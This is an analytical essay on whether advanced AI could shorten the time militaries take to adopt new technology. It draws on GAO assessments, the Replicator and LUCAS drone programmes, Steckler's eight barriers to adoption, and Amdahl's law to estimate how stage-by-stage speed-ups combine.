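# Would Advanced AI Shorten the Time Militaries Take to Adopt It?

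## What an adoption lag is, and why AI might shorten its own

An adoption lag is the time between a technology first working and military units using it well, in numbers that matter. In between, people have to turn it into something soldiers can carry and repair, build it in quantity, find out whether it is safe and effective, get permission to use it, and learn how to fight with it. Fielding, which means delivering a working system to the units that will use it, does not end the lag, because a brigade can have a new system in its stores and still use it badly.

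Most technologies, such as radar, contribute nothing to their own adoption. Artificial intelligence (AI) could shorten its own adoption lag, because an AI system that writes software, designs parts and drafts documents might do some of the work needed to get from a prototype to a trained unit, and the prototype may itself be an AI system. AI specialists and military specialists tend to disagree about whether AI would shorten the lag, and by how much.

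### The stages, in one small drone

The first four of the lag's five stages are design, production, testing and approval. The fifth covers doctrine (an armed force's agreed account of how it fights), training and acceptance by units. A small example from the war in Ukraine illustrates each stage.

Ukrainian pilots steer first-person-view drones into targets while watching the camera feed through goggles. Jamming can cut the radio link in the last stretch, but software that recognises the target can then take over, so losing the link no longer matters. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that highly trained pilots in elite units hit their targets up to 70 or 75% of the time, and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20%. With AI guidance over the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, he said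 the rate rises above 80% after something like 30 minutes' training. He got these figures by talking to pilots and to the organisations that build the systems, some of which have products to sell, so they are a good reporter's estimates, not the results of a controlled trial.

In the design stage, engineers write the drone's recognition software and make it run on a processor cheap enough to be destroyed in each strike. In production, a factory makes thousands of guidance units. In testing, testers fly the drone at vehicles in mud, smoke and snow and count how often it strikes the wrong thing. In approval, lawyers and senior officers decide whether software may steer the final approach with no pilot in control. Then brigades have to fit the drone into their tactics, train pilots on it, and trust it enough to stop overriding it. The adoption lag runs from the prototype's first reliable hits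 to the point where ordinary brigades routinely get such hits. Stages can overlap (a factory may start building before the tests end), so the lag can be shorter than the stages added together.

AI can shorten this lag in two ways. It could speed up design by writing the recognition software, and once built into the drone, it shortens training by taking over the hardest part of the pilot's job. Joshi's 30 minutes comes from the AI in the drone, so it isn't evidence that AI would have sped up the drone's design.

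### Three questions that get confused

Arguments about AI and war often run together how fast AI improves, how fast a force adopts it, and how much adoption changes battles.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) surveys forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the US research organisation RAND. It defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Language models did most of the drafting, under the direction and fact-checking of RAND's researchers. The survey uses "takeoff" for the speed at which capabilities improve and "diffusion" for the speed at which existing capabilities transform the economy. A fast takeoff with slow diffusion would produce extraordinary systems inside laboratories but little visible change outside them, while modest improvements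 that are adopted quickly could change an economy a great deal. An armed force's adoption lag is a matter of diffusion, in a military rather than an economic setting.

Whether the force then fights better is a separate matter. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former deputy assistant secretary of defense under President Biden, said in the same ChinaTalk interview as Joshi that nobody yet knows whether the national security benefits rise in a straight line with how advanced a country's AI is.

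One well-known forecast mixes all three questions. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

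The comparison is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a battle. But the coalition's lead consisted of equipment, such as guided munitions and better tank sights, that its units already had and knew how to use. The Gulf War is therefore evidence about the effect of adopted technology, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on adoption speeding up along with invention. He allows for "many frictions that could slow things down", though he doubts that they would save a military without superintelligence.

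A century of progress in ten years is ten times the old pace. If the adoption lag stayed at, for illustration, eight years, units would be fighting with equipment eighty years behind the laboratory, measured in years of progress at the old pace. Faster invention widens the gap between what exists and what soldiers have if the lag stays the same.

The same gap appears in the wider debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise its opponents cheaply. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else. The dominance doctrine depends on a short adoption lag, at least for the leader, because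 a weapon cannot neutralise rivals who catch up before it reaches units. The replacement doctrine is compatible with a lag of any length.

### The case for a shorter lag

The most concrete argument that AI would speed up its own adoption also comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*. He says early AI models take a lot of "schlep" (tedious work) to be useful, because an organisation has to change its workflows and build infrastructure around them. He expects a "drop-in remote worker" to follow, an AI agent that joins an organisation much as a new employee does, messages its colleagues, uses ordinary software, and can work independently for weeks to finish a project. The organisation would have to change little to use such an agent, because it would fit into an existing job.

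He predicts from this that the drop-in worker may arrive while organisations are still struggling with the schlep of absorbing the intermediate models. Because the new tool would be much more convenient, the value they get from AI would jump, which he calls a "sonic boom". If he is right, a military that takes five years to absorb a chatbot might absorb its successor in far less time, so extrapolating from the chatbot's lag would be misleading.

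Aschenbrenner expects that, once models can automate AI research, the automated engineers would solve the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything else. Sarma and colleagues describe a more general version of this view, the "rapid diffusion" position, in which highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, while commercial and geopolitical competition pushed everyone to hurry. They add Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, in which even partial automation of cognitive work speeds up later adoption. On this view, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to AI adoption, because electricity could not help anyone install it.

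The argument is strongest for desk work. Aschenbrenner's worker does jobs that a person could do remotely, and he allows that robotics might take longer and that social choices or regulation could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law. Weapons are more like medicine than office software, because they are physical, heavily regulated, and can kill people when they go wrong. Much of their production, testing and approval therefore falls under his exceptions. Even for desk work, the comparison with a new employee is less encouraging in a military headquarters, where a new employee may wait months for a security clearance before using the network.

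The limited evidence comes from civilian life and is mixed. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but people who expect slow diffusion argue that adoption should be measured by how deeply AI is integrated into work, not by sign-ups. Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish labour-market data showed minimal effects through early 2024.

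All of these studies used tools that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about how much a 2026 system would help a developer or a staff officer. The gap in the METR trial between what participants believed and what was measured is more likely to last. Much of what armed forces publish about AI consists of users' own estimates of the time it saved them, and readers have reason to want measured times before accepting those estimates.

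### The case against

In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz questions two assumptions behind the idea that AGI would inherently transform war. The first is that AGI will arrive as a single event and immediately let its owner solve previously unsolved problems. AI might instead just keep improving, with no such moment. The second is that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption, which he thinks the history of military innovation shows to be wrong. He worries that US companies will lead the world in AI while old bureaucracy, the budgeting system and the relationship between the executive and Congress slow the US government's use of it. China might reach the same capabilities later but adopt them faster.

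In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to make any changes it requires in recruiting, training or operations. Under this adoption-capacity theory, innovations that demand more money and reorganisation spread more slowly and to fewer states. States that cannot afford an innovation look for alternatives such as alliances.

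The theory suggests that cheap AI engineering could greatly lower the financial barrier to adopting AI. It would probably lower the organisational barrier less, because better code does not reassign officers or abolish a branch of the army. Doctrine, training and acceptance would then take up most of the total adoption time, since they would shorten little.

The drone example complicates this, because guidance software gives an average pilot better results than an elite pilot without it, so a force can skip much of the training it would otherwise have needed. How much an innovation requires of an organisation depends partly on its design, and capable AI might be good at designing things that require little. But Horowitz also raises the possibility in the interview of one person overseeing perhaps 50 strike weapons that each fly the last two kilometres alone. A unit built around one pilot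 per drone could not use these weapons well without changing who does what, who gives the order to strike, and how many people it needs. Aschenbrenner and Horowitz differ most over how much a force typically has to change before very capable AI is any use to it. A plausible guess is that tools that fit into an existing job will spread quickly and new ways of fighting will not, but the large military gains may well come from the new ways of fighting.

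Adoption-capacity theory cannot predict how many years a military will take to adopt a technology, since scholars disagree about how to measure flexibility even in a historical case. To test the theory on terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, Horowitz used a group's age as the measure of its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international history and security, object that this measure does not fit the management research on which the theory draws, and they propose size instead. The length of a lag also depends on where it is taken to end. Innovations often spread along an S-curve, with a slow start and a rapid middle, according to YRIS's *Book Review* of Horowitz's book. If adoption inside a single force has the same shape, a lag that ends with the first few equipped battalions will be much shorter than one that ends with half the army,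 so two estimates can differ by years just because they use different endpoints.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a related argument about whole economies. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, great-power competition shifted during past technological revolutions in favour of the nation that built the institutions to spread a technology broadly, and pioneering the technology did not guarantee an advantage. Ding studies national economies over decades, so his work does not directly estimate how long a battalion waits for a new system. It does explain why the wait matters, because a country with the best laboratories can lose ground to one with decent laboratories and a shorter lag. Aschenbrenner could still reply that AI would be unlike the technologies in Ding's history if it helped to build the institutions for spreading itself.

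Alex Weisiger, also a political scientist at Pennsylvania, is sceptical for other reasons. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI's military advantages would be real but easy to overstate. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany's attack on France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the attackers encircled, and an AGI could at best have identified the most promising gamble. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and netting. Even with AGI, nuclear weapons would still deter, and battlefield victory would not have let the United States impose its preferred government on Afghanistan or Iraq.

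All of that concerns how much a force gains from AI rather than how long it takes to adopt it. A force could adopt AI in six months and run into every limit that Weisiger describes, and another could take fifteen years and then gain a good deal. His essay is therefore no evidence against a shorter lag, though two of his observations bear on the lag indirectly. Firepower between modern armies is so heavy that no system survives long, so a force that relied on AGI would be limited by how fast replacements could be produced and delivered. And if every innovation provokes a counter, a new system is worth most before the enemy adapts, so a force that takes longer than that to adopt it misses much of its value.

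### From the argument to an estimate

Sarma and colleagues call the speed of diffusion a crux, meaning a question whose answer changes what experts forecast, and they doubt that evidence will settle it gradually. Today's adoption figures are consistent with both fast and slow diffusion. Settling the question may require seeing how systems far more capable than today's handle real barriers to adoption.

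The military lag is easier to study than diffusion in general because people can examine its stages separately. The first step is to measure the current lag, since halving it would save two years if it is four years long but seven if it is fourteen. Each stage then needs its own estimate of how much is design, coding and paperwork that AI could do, and how much is waiting for factories, test ranges, signatures or changes of habit. Amdahl's law, a formula borrowed from computing, can then be used to calculate the overall saving, taking into account that speeding up a stage that takes a tenth of the lag can never save more than a tenth of the total. That result needs adjusting for the kind of state doing the adopting, the accidents that faster fielding might cause, and how capable the AI turns out to be.

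## Measuring the lag as it stands

Every year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, calculates how long American weapons take to arrive. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the US Department of Defense (DoD)'s costliest weapon programmes. Seventy-five of them are "major" programmes, such as submarines, missiles and satellites. Of these, 43 have delivered an initial capability, after an average of 132 months (11 years). Another 17 have yet to deliver and are currently scheduled to take an average of 149 months (a little over 12 years). The other 15 have no reported date or a classified one.

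The 149-month figure will probably rise. Eight programmes pushed back tests or production decisions last year without moving their delivery dates, and GAO doubts that they will meet those dates.

### What the official clock counts

GAO measures the time from a programme's formal start to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. Many programmes begin before their technology works, so some of the 11 years is spent on invention. The measure also leaves out the time the rest of the force takes to get the system and learn to fight with it. The first error overstates the adoption lag and the second understates it, so 11 years is a rough guide for large hardware, and the true lag could be longer or shorter.

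Even the official start date can depend on which event is counted. The Army designated its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle a fast-track programme in 2018 but first committed money to it in 2021, and DoD counts the programme's five-year limit from 2021. Anyone estimating a lag should therefore state which events mark its start and end, and use the same two events for every case.

Averages of finished programmes also leave out the failures. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle programme after more than seven years. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years, and the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) finds that, since 1990, DoD's costliest programmes have often failed to deliver a usable capability.

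The same problem is worse for recent, fast cases. If an analyst collects systems that began in 2024 and reached units by the end of 2026, every lag will be under three years, however slow the typical system is, because the slower ones haven't reached units yet. A safer method is to list everything that began in a given year, including what was later cancelled, and measure what share had reached units after two, five and ten years.

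### Stages, working time and waiting time

The next step is to date each stage. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, is a good example because its dates are published in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026). Commanders made an urgent request in 2011, and the Navy awarded a contract in 2012. The aircraft first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

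Fire Scout's lag was one year from contract to first flight, seven years from contract to clearance, or eight years from request to clearance. By the full definition of an adoption lag, it may never have ended. Six of the eight years came after the first flight, so an AI that designed the helicopter overnight would have saved at most two years.

Analysts then have to separate each stage's working time from its waiting time. AI can speed up work directly, but it shortens a wait only if someone changes the rule or the calendar behind it. *From Silicon Valley to the Battlefield*, a 2025 Belfer Center paper on defence start-ups, puts the time to get a weapon on contract, buy it and field it at five years. It also puts the time for a new priority to pass through the normal budget process and reach delivery at two years or more. The paper doesn't break down the five years. If, for illustration,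 two of them were spent waiting for the budget, making all the remaining work ten times faster would cut the lag from 5 years to 2.3.

Waiting and working times are harder to find than milestone dates because programme offices publish milestones but seldom publish how long work spent in a queue. An estimate may have to rest on interviews, or on cases in which most stages were already finished. Ukraine's F-16s are one such case. The fighter had been in service elsewhere for decades, so nobody needed to design or test it. Steckler notes that the United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon after. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine had crashes linked to pilot error and took several more months to fly the jets consistently. The last part of the lag alone therefore took well over a year, even though the country was fighting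 for survival.

### The faster routes

DoD created a quicker path, the middle tier of acquisition, for programmes it expects to prototype or field within five years. If red tape caused most of the lag, programmes on this path should arrive much sooner, but GAO sees growing evidence that they don't.

The trouble is mostly immature technology. Of the 40 programmes that joined the path between 2018 and 2025, 18 joined with technologies below level 7 on DoD's readiness scale, the level at which GAO counts a technology as mature. The F-15EX fighter joined with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber has moved to the ordinary route and now expects to provide an initial capability 14 years after it began.

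This partly supports the case for AI. If immature technology is delaying fast-track programmes, faster engineering could help them more than another procurement reform would. But the F-15EX is a new version of an existing fighter, so its five years are weak evidence of how long a weapon that nobody has built before would take.

### Replicator and LUCAS

Two recent drone programmes show how much the choice of end date can change the verdict. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. As DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported, current and former officials suggested that units had received hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. DoD declined to give a count, so the figure rests on a few people's remarks.

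T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator's first phase, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract when he left. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), the goal is to "procure" thousands, and Allen considered it on track. Replicator came close to success if signed contracts count, but fell far short if the drones had to reach units.

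Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on it, and both blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had used the armed services' existing budgets to avoid creating new offices. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition. Steckler also points to weak American manufacturing and notes that no new doctrine came with the drones. Almost none of these problems came from a shortage of engineering.

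The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a long-range drone that destroys itself on its target, reached the field much faster. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), a squadron was in the Middle East by 3 December, four months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster buying of cheap drones. US forces first used LUCAS in combat in the opening strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, well under a year after the contract.

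SpektreWorks started from an existing design, however. FlightGlobal reports that LUCAS derives from Iran's Shahed-136, reportedly from one that Ukrainian forces recovered, and that the company markets a similar drone as a practice target. The basic idea is older still. The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, compares LUCAS to a munition developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Measured from when the technology first worked, the lag is years or even decades.

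The end date is just as doubtful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* that the drone was not in full-rate production and that the department had shipped what it had. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported plans for mass production more than two weeks after the first strikes.

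LUCAS, the celebrated success, had dozens of drones in stock, while Replicator, the supposed failure, had delivered hundreds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody has said how many LUCAS drones the strikes used up, and Replicator had a year longer. But commentators judged LUCAS by its first use and Replicator by how many drones it delivered. On the available evidence, the adoption lag had not ended for either programme, and a first strike or first delivery should never be treated as its end.

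### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, identifies eight overlapping barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his case study. He also asks which of them would remain in a total war with an equal such as China. He groups the barriers by cause rather than by date, so they match the stages in the table only roughly.

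| Barrier | What it includes | Stage it mainly slows | What Steckler expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Recognising targets and navigating without GPS on a small, cheap processor | Design | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may not yield |
| Cultural inertia | Attachment to familiar aircraft; careers that punish failure | Doctrine, training and acceptance | Persists early on, then gives way |
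| Bureaucratic processes | Requirements, contracts and procurement rules | Approval, and waits between stages | Speeds up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congressional budgets, lobbying, public opposition | Approval, and waits for money | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, labour, batteries, rare earths and chips | Production | Output rises, but missing components and high labour costs remain |
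| Testing and evaluation | Proving that a system is safe and works | Testing | Speeds up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration complexities | Training, logistics, crowded airspace and new doctrine | Doctrine, training and acceptance | Remains hard whatever the urgency |
| Oversight constraints | Human approval of missions and strikes | Use after fielding | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep authority over force |

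Steckler broadly expects war to remove the barriers that come from people not wanting something enough. War does much less to supply a component that no American factory makes, or to teach thousands of units a new way of fighting. His strongest evidence that habit alone can cause delay is the Army's fitness test. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013 and settled on one in 2025, though it had no technical problem to solve.

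Urgency has sped up military adoption in some wars but not in others. Washington set up a War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but the United States had spent two years watching the war and preparing. It rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had public attention and money early on, yet mine-resistant vehicles arrived years after troops had urgently requested them, and new counterinsurgency doctrine also took years. Urgency seems to work best when the whole country feels it, and less well when a distant war competes with an army's other work.

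Steckler's framework is a good checklist of barriers, but he doesn't estimate how many months of delay each one causes. He relies on interviews, his own service and selected cases. Because the barriers overlap, an analyst who assigned months to each and added them up would count some delays twice.

Drones are also among the hardest cases, as Steckler says. He expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and scale, and cheaper to test. An average over both kinds would not describe either one well, and it would fall if the share of software rose, even if every programme took as long as before.

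The measured lag for software also depends on the start date. The US military recently added Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to the Maven targeting system. That adoption looks quick if timed from the model's release, but Maven had been in development since 2017 and was already part of targeting work. Software can also be slow to adopt. The GPS control system that took 13 years is largely software, and in 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

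### Separating AI from urgency and reform

LUCAS is a modern, autonomous weapon, but the explanations given for its quick arrival don't include AI speeding up adoption. The explanations are a copied design, a cheap and expendable product, a 2022 programme for speeding up purchases, and an order from the top. The officials in The New Arab's report credit lessons from watching Ukraine. Ukraine has gone further, cutting its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, mainly by accepting more failures.

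Reform also complicates the comparison. Since 2025 DoD has abolished its formal requirements process, merged purchasing offices and, in January 2026, issued an AI strategy, while Congress rewrote procurement law. DoD also lost roughly 8% of its civilian workforce, which probably slows its work. A programme that starts in 2026 differs from one that started in 2020 in all these ways as well as in its AI tools, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. An Army study of reforms from 1960 to 2009 found only minor improvements, which suggests that reform alone would have a modest effect.

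Even when all the dates are right, AI can get credit for time that war saved. Suppose that a peacetime lag is 12 years, that war alone would cut it to four, and that AI would then halve what is left. The lag falls from 12 years to two, but crediting AI with all ten years would ignore the effect of war. Speed-up factors (the old duration divided by the new one) are a fairer measure, with wartime urgency contributing a factor of three and AI a factor of two. Even these factors can't simply be multiplied if urgency and AI remove the same delay, as when the government abolishes a form that AI would otherwise have filled in.

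The stage at which time was saved is a better clue to the cause. If AI is responsible, working time should shrink in stages that involve a lot of coding, analysis and drafting. Shorter waits for funding and approval would more likely be due to urgency or reform. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar projects under the same rules in the same months, some with AI tools and some without, and following both groups until ordinary units were using the results.

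## Combining stage speed-ups with Amdahl's law

Once an analyst has dated a programme's stages and estimated how much AI would shorten each one, Amdahl's law turns the estimates into a single figure for the adoption lag. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the fraction of the original time that AI doesn't shorten, and p/s is what remains of the fraction it does. However large s is, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI can speed up only half of a ten-year lag, the lag will stay above five years however good the AI is.

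Amdahl's law comes from a dispute over computer design, in which Gene Amdahl (1967) of IBM argued for building one faster processor rather than linking many together. He reported that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which probably had to run one after another. He thought engineers might halve the housekeeping but would almost certainly not cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a machine at most five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equations, and the formula is a later summary of his argument.

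### A ten-year programme

Take an invented programme that lasts ten years, with each stage starting when the one before it ends. All the figures are in years.

| Stage | Today | Design ten times faster | Design instant | Every stage faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Production | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
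| Doctrine, training and acceptance by units | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 6 | 3.15 |

With design ten times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 10, so the programme runs about 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.6 + 0.04)) and takes 6.4 years. An AI that designed the weapon instantly would save only about five more months, because the other six years are spent on other stages.

When several stages speed up by different amounts, it is easiest to divide each stage's old duration by its speed-up factor and add the results. In the last column, design is again ten times faster, production, testing and approval are twice as fast, and doctrine, training and acceptance are three times as fast. The lag falls to 3.15 years. Production and testing are now the bottlenecks, taking up nearly two-thirds of the lag, compared with 40% before. Doubling the speed of testing again would save six months, while making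 design a hundred times faster instead of ten would save a little over four months.

The overall speed-up factor is about 3.2. A common mistake is to average the factors in the last column, weighted by the length of each stage, which gives 5.35 and implies a lag of under two years. This average is too high because it gives design's factor of ten a weight of 40%, although design then takes only five months and speeding it up further could save no more than that.

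A tenfold speed-up of a whole stage is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because Amdahl's law applies within stages too. Suppose that three of the four design years are engineering work that AI does twenty times faster, and the fourth is spent waiting for prototype parts. Design then takes 1.15 years, which is 3.5 times faster, and the programme takes 7.15 years rather than 6.4. The year of waiting is a floor, the shortest time the stage can take however capable the AI is. For design to go ten times faster, its floor would have to be under five months.

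### When stages overlap

Real programmes overlap their stages, so the lag equals the length of the critical path, the longest chain of stages that have to follow one another. Suppose that production in the ten-year programme starts as soon as design ends, while testers and then lawyers examine the first copies. Testing and approval together take 2.5 years and production takes two, so production no longer adds to the total and the programme lasts 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8 years.

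An AI that made production instant would now save no time, because the finished weapons would sit in a warehouse until they were approved. An AI that made testing four times faster would save a year and a half, cutting testing and approval to one year. But production would still take two years, so the programme would last 7.5 years. A test centre could truthfully report saving a year and a half, even though units would get the weapon only six months sooner.

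The arithmetic also assumes that speeding up one stage doesn't change how long the others take, which may be false. Steckler gives the example of THAAD, an American missile defence system that went on contract in 1992, began testing in 1995 and reached its first unit only in 2008. After years of failed tests, its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. If AI helps engineers rush out a poor design, extra testing will use up some of the time saved. If it helps them find faults before anyone builds the weapon, testing will also take less time, even if AI isn't used in the tests themselves.

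### The bottleneck argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument that slow stages will limit what AI changes. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which comes after new capabilities have been built into products, users have changed their habits, and organisations and laws have adapted. Many of the limits on this process lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect those limits to persist even if AI learns to improve its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

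One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is close to a real-world test of Amdahl's law. New AI capabilities now reach users almost instantly, whereas people in the 1990s waited years for computers and internet connections to become affordable. That stage of adoption has nearly vanished, but they think adoption as a whole is only slightly faster. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Users' habits were the slow stage, and OpenAI bypassed them in a day by releasing GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically. Use of the thinking models then rose dramatically.

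They also say that AI tends to speed up the parts of a workflow that are not bottlenecks, because earlier waves of technology have already taken the easy gains, while regulation and other outside constraints protect the real bottlenecks. This fits the Replicator drone programme, whose problems were mostly with contracts and committees. It fits less well with GAO's finding that immature technology, an engineering problem, is holding up many of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, or with the invented programme above, where design is the longest stage. Whether AI speeds up the slowest stage therefore depends on the weapon.

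Economists reach a similar conclusion with "weak-link" models, in which every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have worked one out in detail. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines did a share of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the tasks account for a share x of GDP, output rises by a factor of

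(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − x), the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The two economists think σ is around 0.3. In that case, automating a third of GDP, roughly all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, would raise output by 18%. If σ were three quarters, the same automation would more than triple output.

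A weapons programme behaves as if σ were one half when it runs its stages strictly in sequence, and as if σ were zero when it runs them all at once, because the longest stage alone then determines when it finishes. Overlapping the stages therefore shortens the lag but makes it depend even more on the slowest stage.

The same models can produce very fast change once automation reaches the last tasks. If AI continues past patterns, Jones and Tonetti's simulated US growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (The paper is a draft whose numbers may change.) *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.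 A blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. That dispute is about how quickly AI will reach the slow tasks, which Amdahl's law does not predict.

*Steel, Sweat, and Silicon* (Lavelle, 2025) applies the bottleneck argument to weapons. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, starts from the idea that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step from battlefield observation to mass production. If AGI made intelligence abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that carry data back from combat. Robots are still clumsy at much of the work of building weapons, and an AI without fresh measurements would solve the wrong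 problems.

He therefore wants the United States to remove these bottlenecks before AGI arrives. The government would place steady orders for large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, giving companies a reason to build factories that can switch quickly between designs. Programme offices would move money from maintaining old equipment to producing new equipment. Satellite links would carry the data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine mission to an American data centre within seconds. He also suggests building drone factories before the software for autonomous flight is good enough, so that the hardware is ready when the software is.

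His advice is more convincing than his forecast that military innovation could go from taking decades to taking "mere weeks". Cutting a ten-year lag to ten weeks requires an overall speed-up of 52, and no stage on the critical path could last longer than ten weeks. His own account of factories and test ranges makes that hard to believe for most hardware. But a test range that saves a year does so whether or not AGI arrives, and that year matters more if AGI does arrive, because the technology that units are waiting for will be improving faster.

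### Ways around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes the list of stages and their order as given, but an organisation can change both. In the same 1967 paper, Amdahl expected computer engineers to keep finding ways around bottlenecks, as they always had. He wrote that nobody could easily foresee how, because any bottleneck that was easy to remove would already be gone. Engineers did keep finding ways, although users' productivity rose far less than hardware improved. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

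One way around this limit is to redesign the process. The technology publisher O'Reilly, recounting a conversation with Narayanan, writes that early attempts to electrify factories brought little advantage. The large gains came once owners replaced the central engine with a motor for each machine and laid out the floor to suit the work. Narayanan uses the episode in a talk at the World Bank to show that new technology spreads only as fast as organisations change. It also shows that redesigning a process can bring gains that a better engine can't. A military might similarly send a cheap drone to a few units after brief trials and use its combat flights as the test, with AI sorting through the data each night. An AI could propose such a scheme in an afternoon, but the officials responsible for the old procedure would still have to give it up.

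AI could also make it easier to overlap stages. Programmes usually wait until the design settles to write manuals, training courses and safety paperwork, because every design change means rewriting them. If AI can rewrite them overnight, staff can start them years earlier. This helps much less with physical production, because a design change can still leave a factory with the wrong tools. The B-29's engine trouble shows the risk of overlapping physical stages.

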